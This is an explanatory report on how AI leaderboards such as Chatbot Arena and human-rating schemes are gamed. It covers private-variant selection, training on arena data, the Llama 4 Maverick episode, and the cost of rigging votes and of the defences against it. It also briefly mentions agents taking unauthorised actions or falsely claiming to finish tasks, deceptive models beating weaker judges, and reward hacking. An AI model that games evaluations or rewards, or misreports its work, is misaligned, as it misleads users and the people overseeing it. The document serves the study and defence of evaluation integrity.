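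To find private variants, the researchers collected a sample of battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in March, just before the company released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, so some attributions may be mistaken.

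The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. This 17-point gap is within the margin of error of about 30 points, so it doesn't indicate a flaw in the scoring, but it shows how far luck can move a model's rank. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap just outside the margin of error of about 34 points.

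How much a company gains from such testing is in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimate from a simulation that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same version of the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The 11-point estimate is close to the 14 points in the table above.

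The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. Arena counts only luck as an error, arguing that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require their scores to vary by about 27 points, four times the chance error after 3,000 votes. The gap between Cohere's two larger variants makes that much variation plausible, but one pair is weak evidence.

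Arena is right that the effect of luck fades. Its argument about real differences holds if the variants differ in accuracy or clarity, but not if they differ mainly in how charming voters find them. Neither side measured which was true of any company's private variants, so the size of the lasting distortion is unknown.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. Even a policy that applies equally to everyone favours companies that can afford to build many variants and those that knew to ask.

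### Training on arena data

Testing on Arena also gives a company data. Every battle sends a user's prompt to two models, and companies that run their own models can keep all the prompts they receive. When Cohere increased its variants on the site from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that models from OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and models from Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

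It also objected that the paper understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The researchers' figure is close to that, at 38.6%, when it includes the 8.9% that went to fully open-source models. Some of the open-weight models come from Google and Meta, so this total overstates what smaller developers received.

Past prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and about 9% reappeared with at most slight changes. To estimate how much a company could gain from this data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters for the same number of steps. They varied only the share of training examples taken from Arena and used general instruction data for the rest. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from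 ArenaHard, a test built from difficult arena prompts.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 112% is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The absolute increase was 26 percentage points, most of which came from the first 30% of arena data.

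Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would gain 112% on the live site. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the human rankings. But that correlation comes from models built for many purposes, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that it would hold for a model trained specifically on arena data.

It is also unclear what the model learned from the arena data. The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena, but MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at real conversations without improving on it. A blind comparison on users' prompts from another service would have separated useful conversational skill from habits that suit only Arena's voters. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps with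 arena-like prompts, which is enough to give companies with more access to that data an advantage.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But voters had judged a different version from the one Meta released. In fine print, Meta described the version they judged as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database. Users soon noticed that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in battles.

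Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and adding the public version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". AI News reported that the public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name.

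The votes were a fair record of which answers people liked, but they misled anyone who used the ranking to choose a model, because the model that had earned second place was not the one they could download. Meta has not disclosed everything it changed, so tone and emojis may not account for the whole difference in rank. It is also unknown whether the experimental version was one of the 27 private variants, or whether Meta chose it for its score.

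### Removing the effect of style

Arena had been trying to separate style from content since 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of an answer to the Bradley–Terry formula: its length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=s_i-s_j+\gamma z,\qquad z=\frac{\ell_i-\ell_j}{\ell_i+\ell_j}$$

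where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores and $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the lengths of their answers. The regression estimates $\gamma$, the effect of length on votes, at the same time as the scores. Dividing by the combined length means that 20 extra words count for much more in a short answer than in a long one.

Suppose one model usually writes 600 words where its rival writes 200, so $z$ is 0.5, and suppose $\gamma$ is 0.4. Length then adds 0.2 to the left-hand side of the formula. If the wordier model wins 58% of the votes, its raw lead is 56 points. Subtracting the effect of length reduces the lead to 21 points, so we would expect the model to win 53% of the votes if both wrote equally long answers.

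In the real data, length had by far the largest effect of the four. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Voters' preference for length and formatting had therefore changed which models appeared to be best.

The correction can remove real differences in quality. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and also more useful, so the regression may attribute some of that usefulness to length. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and planned randomised trials. In such a trial, voters could see the same content with and without headings, so any difference in votes would be due to the headings.

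The adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone has measured. A model whose answers flatter users or sound too confident keeps its advantage. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), and noted that other unmeasured influences might remain. The regression also estimates the effect of length from how the gap in length between two models' answers varies across battles. If one model's answers were always three times as long as other models', the regression could hardly separate the effect of their length from that of their content.

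Style control changes the published score but not the votes, so a company that trains directly on arena votes can still teach its model to write long, heavily formatted answers. This may take very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) found that models trained to predict people's preferences favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data can instil a strong preference of this kind.

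Arena now corrects for other influences in the same way. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. In May, Arena added a term for each bias before counting the votes.

### What Arena changed

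After the dispute, Arena promised clearer rules. According to its changelog, since September 2025 it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the mark once enough new votes arrive. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 2026, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. It requires a company that wants a score for a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it.

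The researchers had asked for more than this:

| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the results for unreleased models to the company privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Any company may test several, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportion | Arena may retire outdated or outclassed models and sets no proportions |
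| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often |
| Disclose every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The preliminary label addresses the problem of luck, because fresh votes show whether the chosen variant scored well by chance. It doesn't help when a variant wins because voters like its style, since new voters will like it too. Readers also cannot see how many variants a company tried. A company may withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but it cannot stop the test of a public one. Arena also still shares conversation data from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

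Arena regards this help as part of its purpose. The Decoder quotes it as calling it "a positive thing" if early tests and data help developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. This is reasonable if votes measure what is good for users, but if they measure it only in part, the same service also helps companies exploit whatever else wins votes.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

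Arena, once a university project, launched a paid service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. The service uses feedback from Arena's users to analyse models in detail for developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. This figure scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, and customers pay according to use, so it could fall quickly if they ordered fewer evaluations. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

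Arena has a conflict of interest because it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It could lose business by adopting rules that large developers dislike, such as publishing all of the developers' private test scores. But it also has a commercial motive to keep its rankings credible, since developers would have little reason to pay for evaluations from a site that nobody trusted. No source documents payment changing a model's rank. Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check how votes become scores, but they can't check the private tests because the public data leave those out.

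The paid service could also make votes less informative even without favouritism. From detailed reports on what voters like and dislike, a developer can learn both where its model falls short and which habits win votes. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the reports make the signal easier to manipulate, while customers and investors who follow the ranking raise the stakes.

Arena has started to rank models on more than votes. In June 2026 it opened a leaderboard for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. The leaderboard uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. In October Arena added an index of unauthorised actions, misattributed statements and false claims to have finished a task. These signals can also mislead. Until 30 September, Arena measured how well an agent follows instructions only by whether it fixed a mistake after a user corrected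 it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and an agent that made none earned no credit. The measure now covers every turn that Arena is able to judge.

### Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh place

In the arena ranking of 23 November 2026, reported by IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. But in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranks the same model first of 74 on its Intelligence Index, which it compiles from its own tests. Google may have tuned its model to please voters, or voters may no longer be able to recognise the best model.

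The margin of error for the difference between the two models is about 13 points, so the 24-point lead is probably real. The 10-point gap between Fable 5.2 and third place is within the margin. Even if the 24-point lead is real, voters choose Gemini 4 Carbon only about 53% of the time.

A more important reason is that the two rankings measure different things. Fable 5.2 averaged 44 minutes and about $27 per task in the Intelligence Index. Arena's text ranking is based on people's quick choices between two answers to whatever they asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for long and difficult tasks, but finds that for most everyday purposes it isn't noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, which had 1506 points in Arena's text ranking. If several models answer ordinary questions about equally well, small differences in style can decide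 their order, even if no company has tried to exploit them.

Arena's other leaderboards support this explanation, because users did recognise Fable 5.2's strengths on tasks that made them visible. On web development, where users can see whether a page works, it ranked first, 55 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. It also led the ranking of agents by a wide margin.

None of this rules out gaming by any of the companies. Several kinds of evidence would help to detect it:

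- *A complete record of private tests.* This would show how many variants each company tried and how far the published one had stood out. Many variants with widely differing scores would leave the most room for selection.
- *Scores from fresh votes alone.* A clear drop after release would point to luck in the earlier test. Gemini 4 Carbon's score was 1527 on both 23 and 30 November, but this is no evidence either way, because its vote count had not grown from about 4,260.
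- *Rankings from other voters.* Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also uses people's choices and corrects for length, formatting and loading time. A model that does much better on Arena than there, on similar prompts, may have adapted to Arena in particular. A model that flatters everyone would do well on both.

The most direct test would compare arena votes with careful judgements of the same answers, using a model's versions from before and after tuning. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, and arena voters prefer the new version 56% of the time, a gain of about 42 rating points. Experts then check the facts and run the code in each pair of answers, and choose the better one without knowing which version wrote it. If they also prefer the new version 56% of the time, the votes reflect a real improvement. If they split evenly, with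 a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, the company has gained votes without making its answers more accurate or useful. Arena could run this test on the variants that companies already submit.

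## Making false ratings costly and honest ratings worthwhile

The defence against false ratings is mainly economic. Suppose a batch of false ratings costs $C$ and raises the chance of some result by $\Delta p$, and the result is worth $G$ to whoever pays for them. Buying them makes no sense as long as

$$C>\Delta p\,G$$

Most ways a platform can raise $C$ also burden honest users, who gain almost nothing from rating. Suppose a site gets 1,000 honest ratings and 100 false ones, then starts to require a login. If the login requirement prevents 60% of the honest ratings but only 50% of the false ones, the share of ratings that are false rises from 9% to 11%.

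### What a fake review costs on Amazon

Prices for false ratings are best documented in online shopping. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product and leaves a five-star review, and the seller refunds the purchase through PayPal. Because the recruit bought the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24.

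The seller recovers part of the refund, because Amazon passes on the price of the sale minus its own commission. Let $P$ be the price, $\lambda$ the share of it left after production costs, $c$ Amazon's commission, $\tau$ the sales tax and $F$ the PayPal fee, the last three also as shares of the price. Without an extra payment to the reviewer, one fake review costs the seller

$$P\,(1-\lambda+\tau+F+c)$$

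and each genuine sale that it brings in earns $P(\lambda-c)$. He and colleagues give the example of two products that both sell for $25, with a commission of 8%:

| | Product that costs $15 to make | Product that costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review | $19.40 | $24.40 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Genuine sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

In this example the cheaper product is also the worse one, so its seller needs fewer extra sales to justify a fake review. In Dellarocas's favourable case, by contrast, better firms gain more from manipulation. The data are consistent with the example. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products.

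In the first two weeks of a campaign, the average new rating rose by about 0.11 stars. The number of weekly reviews roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of those extra sales were the recruits' own purchases, so the figures don't show how much sellers earned. Amazon deleted a large number of reviews during one short period, which let He and colleagues show that the bought reviews caused sales to rise. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions missed the usual boost, and their products sold less well than those of sellers who had bought at other times.

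Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, and it seems to have chosen them accurately. But the deletions came on average more than 100 days late, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By then the sellers had made their extra sales. A platform that wants to deter false ratings has to remove them before anyone acts on them, even if it makes more mistakes.

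Sellers had little reason to buy bad reviews for a rival, since they would have to refund the full price of the rival's product. Arena lacks this protection because voting requires no purchase, and voting against a competitor is as easy as voting for one's own model.

### The price of moving a model on Arena

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) estimates how many false votes it would take to change Arena's ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers and added simulated votes to 1.67 million real ones, without affecting the live site. The simulated attacker recognises the target model 95% of the time, despite the anonymous labels, and votes for or against it whenever it appears.

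Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 false votes. The easiest took 163, and the two hardest took 1,236 and 3,125. Models near the bottom had fewer real votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked model rose four places with 381 false votes.

The attacker also has to sit through many battles in which the target doesn't appear. Pushing the leading model down to second place took only 557 votes but about 35,000 battles. Huang and colleagues therefore count every battle as an action and write the cost of an attack as

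$$C=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The fixed cost covers preparing to recognise the target. The researchers put it at no more than $440, and without defences it is almost the only cost, since one account can do everything and each battle is free.

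The paper gives no price for an account or for passing a challenge meant to block bots, so the table assumes $1 per account and one cent per challenge, with a limit of 100 battles per account. The only defence the paper prices is a rule that counts each prompt only once, which forces the attacker to prepare again for every battle at about $2.20 each.

| Defences against a 35,000-battle attack | Accounts | Actions | Fixed cost | Total |
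|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $440 | $440 |
| Login, limit and challenges | $350 | $350 | $440 | $1,140 |
| The same, and each prompt counts only once | $350 | $77,350 | $0 | $77,700 |

At these prices, the login, limit and challenges together less than triple the cost, and the rule on prompts then multiplies it by almost 70. That rule is weaker against a company promoting its own model, because the company may be able to recognise the model's answers without this preparation.

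An attacker might also need far fewer battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that the Bradley–Terry model calculates all the scores together, so an attacker can shift the target's rank by voting in any battle, even one between two other models. In simulations on a similar set of 1.7 million votes, they improved a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. In a longer simulation, they raised one small Microsoft model by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

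This matters for the defences because most of the cost in the table comes from the number of battles. If 500 were enough, the strictest set of defences would raise the attack's cost to only about $1,110. A daily limit on votes would also do little, since a handful of accounts could cast 500 votes in a few days.

False votes affect new models most, because each one counts for more when there are few real votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had about 4,260 votes in November 2026. If a model with that many votes had won half of them against equally strong opponents, about 126 extra wins from false votes would raise its score by 10 points. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for listing a model under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, 30 would be enough. These figures assume that Arena's filters catch none of the false votes. Later honest votes would dilute the effect.

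### What the defences cost honest voters

LMArena (2025) listed its safeguards in a policy published that May and has since announced one more. The table compares them with the defences Huang and colleagues discuss.

| Defence | Cost to honest users | Use on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Loss of anonymity | Planned in May 2025, as an option |
| Limit on votes | Keen voters have to stop | Daily limit per network address |
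| Challenges | Delay, if users have to solve a puzzle | A background check on every chat and vote |
| Counting each prompt once | People who ask common questions lose their vote | Thins out only the most frequent prompts |
| Detecting unusual voters | People with unusual tastes may lose their votes | In use, with a further filter since September 2025 |
| Noise in published scores | A less accurate ranking for everyone | Not listed |

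If a site requires a login, each fake account costs as much as the email address, phone number or social media profile needed to create it. Most honest users already have one of these, so they pay nothing extra. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they are not anonymous. Someone who would ask about a rash or a debt anonymously might ask for a poem instead when logged in, and the votes would then be less informative about the questions that matter most to users.

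Some smaller arenas have accepted this drawback. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, people who compare synthetic voices on the site must sign in with an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of both clips before they can vote. Only votes on lines from the site's own pool change the public ratings. This gives the site control over the prompts, but the ratings no longer reflect how the voices handle sentences that users need.

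Limiting the votes per account means an attacker needs more accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest the median number of votes cast by honest users as one option for the limit. The 1.67 million votes in their data came from 477,322 users, or about 3.5 each. A limit of three battles per account would force the 35,000-battle attacker to obtain 11,667 accounts instead of 350, but it would also discard many votes from the most active honest users. Arena announced a daily limit in 2025 but tells users in its current *FAQ* that they may submit as many votes as they like, so its position on limits is unclear.

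A platform can detect unusual voters by comparing their choices with those of past honest users. Huang and colleagues tested a rule that flags a voter if an honest person would produce such an unusual record less than 1% of the time. It caught attackers who voted at random in battles without their target, but an attacker could escape it by following the public ranking in those battles. The rule also flags about one honest voter in a hundred, which would be nearly 4,800 of the users in their data.

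The September 2025 filter works on a similar principle. Arena said it was meant to remove votes from people who choose arbitrarily instead of judging quality. Removing these votes should reduce noise. But a filter that looks only at voting patterns may not be able to distinguish a hired voter from someone who knows something others don't, such as a doctor who keeps voting against a popular but medically unreliable model.

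A platform can add noise to its published scores to try to catch attackers who copy the ranking. Anyone who follows the slightly wrong ranking will repeat its mistakes, which the platform can look for. In the researchers' tests, more noise made attackers easier to catch but scrambled the ranking more. Scores at the top of Arena's ranking are close, so the site can add little noise without changing the order. If two models are 5 points apart and the site adds an independent error of about 10 points to each score, it will publish them in the wrong order 36% of the time.

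Noise also conflicts with openness. In 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce the scores, but an attacker could have reproduced them too. Arena now promises to release only a fraction of its data, which would make noise more feasible but also makes the ranking harder for outsiders to check.

Huang and colleagues accept that a buyer with enough money could get around all of these measures by hiring many real people, who would pass every test. A bill of $77,700 would be small for a company that valued first place at millions of dollars, so the main deterrent for large developers is probably the scandal that would follow if someone revealed the scheme.

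### Rigging attempts and bets on the leader

When Huang and colleagues published their results, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard in this way, and its changelog entries from late April to October 2026 mention no vote rigging. As with campaigns on feedback buttons, this is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred. In *Preventing cheating*, dylanebert, who runs a smaller site that ranks generators of 3D models, reported that users had tried to skew votes against certain models even after the site began requiring a login. The operator responded by excluding some users from the count.

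Prediction markets have given outsiders a financial reason to try the same on Arena. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, opened a market on the ranking's leader in November 2024, according to Hiner (2025, *Prediction markets*). Monthly trading on AI prediction markets had reached about $20 million by August 2025, according to Raab (2025, *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*). These markets define the "best AI model" as the one that ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard when the contract settles, according to the betting-odds site DeFi Rate.

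Suppose a gambler buys 20,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a certain model is first at the end of the month. If false votes raise the chance of this from 40% to 70%, they add $6,000 to the expected payout, so the attack is worth paying for at $1,140 but not at $77,700. The gain also depends on how much other people are willing to bet. According to Struct's *will zai have the best ai model at the end of december*, only about $2,000 had been traded in a market on whether the Chinese company Z.ai will lead at the end of December 2026, so nobody could have won much by rigging it.

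The terms of these bets make rigging easier than necessary. The Z.ai market settles on the ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December, so false votes only have to stay in the count until then. It also uses scores without style control, which don't correct for the advantage of long and heavily formatted answers. Exchanges could instead settle on a model's average score over the month. A 10-point boost that lasted three days would then add only one point.

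An anonymous internet user claimed to have rigged arena votes and won more than $10,000 by betting on the outcome. Arena responded that its defences would stop such an attack. Neither side has published evidence that settles whether the votes counted, so the claim shows that people have noticed the opportunity but not that anyone has succeeded.

### Hidden test questions

A company can also make honest work more profitable for paid raters. The simplest way is to mix in test questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have answers the company already knows. It can then pay a bonus for correct answers or drop raters who get too many wrong.

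How large the bonus must be depends on how often the tests appear and how well a lazy rater does on them. Suppose careful reading costs a rater 20 cents' worth of extra effort per preference pair and gives the right answer 90% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time. If a share $q$ of the pairs are tests and each correct test earns a bonus $b$, careful reading pays when

$$q\,b\,(0.9-0.5)\ge \$0.20$$

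If 5% of the pairs are tests, the bonus has to be at least $10. A careful rater then earns an average of 45 cents per pair in bonuses, and the company can recover some of that by lowering the basic rate. The company could instead make 20% of the pairs tests and offer a $2.50 bonus, but then a fifth of the work would produce no new labels.

Language models weaken this incentive. If a rater can copy a model that gets 85% of the tests right, careful reading improves the score by only 5 percentage points, and the bonus has to rise to $80. A company could choose pairs that the best available models often get wrong. If copying is right only half the time, it is no better than guessing, and a $10 bonus is enough again. Such pairs become harder to find as models improve, and someone has to establish the right answers without relying on a model.

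*Incentivizing High-quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studied tests of this kind for preference data. The researchers concluded that a good test question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the rest of the work. In an experiment with paid annotators, such questions revealed more about the quality of people's work than the usual attention checks did. Those checks instruct a rater to pick a particular option, which is odd enough that a rater who skims can still notice it.

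The method's main limitation is that the company must be certain of the right answer. It can test whether a rater spots a wrong date or a program that doesn't run, but it can't easily test whether a rater has honestly reported which of two condolence messages feels kinder, because that question has no known correct answer.

### Paying raters for informative agreement

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions without an answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original version in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). A rater's pay depends on how well their report predicts another rater's report on the same thing. An honest report is the best predictor as long as the other rater is honest too.

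Paying two raters just for agreeing doesn't work well, because they can agree without reading anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) corrected for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A rater gains when their label matches a partner's label on the same answer, and loses when it matches the partner's label on an unrelated answer.

Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are good and a careful rater judges each one correctly 90% of the time. Two careful raters whose mistakes are independent agree on 82% of answers. Each calls 74% of answers good, so their labels on unrelated answers match 61.5% of the time by chance. The table shows each rater's average pay if a match is worth $1.

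| Behaviour of the two raters | Pay for simple agreement | Pay after subtracting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | $0.82 | $0.20 |
| One reads carefully, the other always says "good" | $0.74 | $0 |
| Both always say "good" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Both copy one language model that is right 90% of the time | $1.00 | $0.38 |
| Both call the longer half of the answers good | $1.00 | $0.50 |

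When raters are rewarded only for agreeing, they earn most by always saying "good". The correction removes that reward because labels that never vary match just as often on unrelated answers. If a rater's partner reads carefully, the correction also makes careful reading a better choice than giving every answer the same label.

The correction can't fix the problems in the last two rows. Length varies from answer to answer, so two raters who both go by length agree far more often than chance would predict. They earn over twice as much as careful raters without judging the answers. Raters who copy the same language model also earn more than raters who read the answers, because the copied ratings share the same mistakes. Even a rater with a careful partner loses nothing by copying if the model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the partner's. The rater still earns 20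 cents and saves the effort.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is unavoidable for peer prediction whenever raters can coordinate on a clue that takes little effort to get about what they are judging. They recommend having trusted evaluators check a random sample of the work, then paying raters for agreeing with the evaluators on those items and a fixed amount for the rest. In their analysis, this simpler scheme provided stronger incentives than many forms of peer prediction while needing fewer trusted checks. It is essentially the same as using hidden test questions, except that the company can pick the items after the raters have finished, so raters can't recognise them.

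### The Bayesian truth serum

Agreement payments have another drawback when opinions differ. A rater who knows that most people like warm replies may hide a preference for blunt ones. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in *Science* in 2004, is designed to protect such minority views. Each rater gives their own answer and also predicts how many other people will give each answer. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. For someone who chose answer $k$, this part of the score is

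$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who chose $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of raters prefer the blunt reply, but people predicted about 30%. Choosing it scores $\ln(0.40/0.30)$, or 0.29. The warm reply is more popular, at 60%, but people predicted 70%, so choosing it scores $-0.15$. Raters don't know these figures when they answer, so the method relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers blunt replies will therefore tend to think blunt replies are more popular than people predict on average, and will expect an honest answer to score well.

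The method has had some success in surveys. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told one group that truthful answers would increase a charitable donation calculated with the truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud, but the researchers could not check individual answers.

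Using the truth serum on preference pairs would be expensive. It needs many raters to answer the same question, and each must also make a prediction, while companies often collect only one or a few labels per pair. It also assumes that raters start from similar beliefs about the population. It may therefore suit occasional policy questions, such as how blunt an assistant should be, better than millions of routine comparisons.

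Neither method works for ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Usually only one person reads a private conversation, so there is no other rating to compare theirs with, and showing the conversation to someone else would raise privacy problems.

### Trials with people and with AI raters

Experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014) ran the first controlled online test of peer prediction as a repeated game, where players could learn from earlier rounds. The players learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing about what they had seen. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest. Telling the truth in the game took no more effort than lying, so the payments could only give players a reason to stop being honest. Peer prediction may do less badly against a flat fee when raters have to read long answers,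 because reading takes effort and a flat fee gives them a reason to skip it. But a company that introduced such payments could still end up with worse labels than before, and the labels would look better because raters agreed more often.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to AI systems by scoring a model's answer on how much it helped a small model predict what other models would say. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on this score recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost in earlier training, although the model computing the rewards had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also worked as an evaluation method against deceptive models much larger than the model doing the scoring, whereas a language model that judged the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

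These results concern statements that are true or false, where models can agree because they know the same facts as well as because they share habits. On matters of taste, shared habits may explain most of the agreement. Many models learned from similar text and similar human ratings, so if they all favour long or flattering answers, each one's preference will predict the others', and peer prediction will reward it. Using AI raters from different developers reduces the problem only to the extent that their biases differ. A company could check this before paying for any labels by giving the raters pairs of answers that are identical except that one is padded or flattering. If all the raters choose that one, their agreement is very weak evidence that an answer is better.

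## Weighting and withholding feedback so that it stays informative

Training on ratings makes them less informative even when raters are honest, so a company still has to decide how heavily to train on them and which measures to keep out of training. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the company should give a manipulable signal less weight than the latest data support, and keep to that weight. No single training setting does this, but several approximate it.

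### Smaller weights where flattery is easy

The most direct option is to give ratings a small weight in the training reward. Meta's trial partly supports this. Per extra heart, the lower weight on predicted hearts reduced helpfulness less than the further increase to the higher weight did, but the lower weight alone caused most of the rise in farewells. Han and colleagues still consider reward hacking an open problem.

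One weight for every kind of question is wasteful. Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on the data that are easiest to manipulate, and the same logic applies to prompts. Let $k$ be the spread of gaming relative to the spread of quality. If the two are uncorrelated, the best weight solves

$$2k^2\beta^3+\beta=1$$

Suppose half of all prompts are sums, with $k=0.25$, and half ask for comments on a poem, with $k=2$. The best weights are 0.91 for sums and 0.42 for poems. The best single weight for both is 0.50, which raises the average loss from 0.26 to 0.38. A company could estimate $k$ for real prompts by training at a few different weights and having experts check how far ratings rise without the answers improving.

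A company can also make the signal itself harder to exploit. Meta's researchers made sure their reward model gave little advantage to longer answers, and training on it changed answer length by no more than 2%. But *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that partial repairs can backfire in markets where evaluations set prices such as wages or credit terms. When a metric becomes somewhat harder to game, people trust it more, which can increase the incentive to game it.

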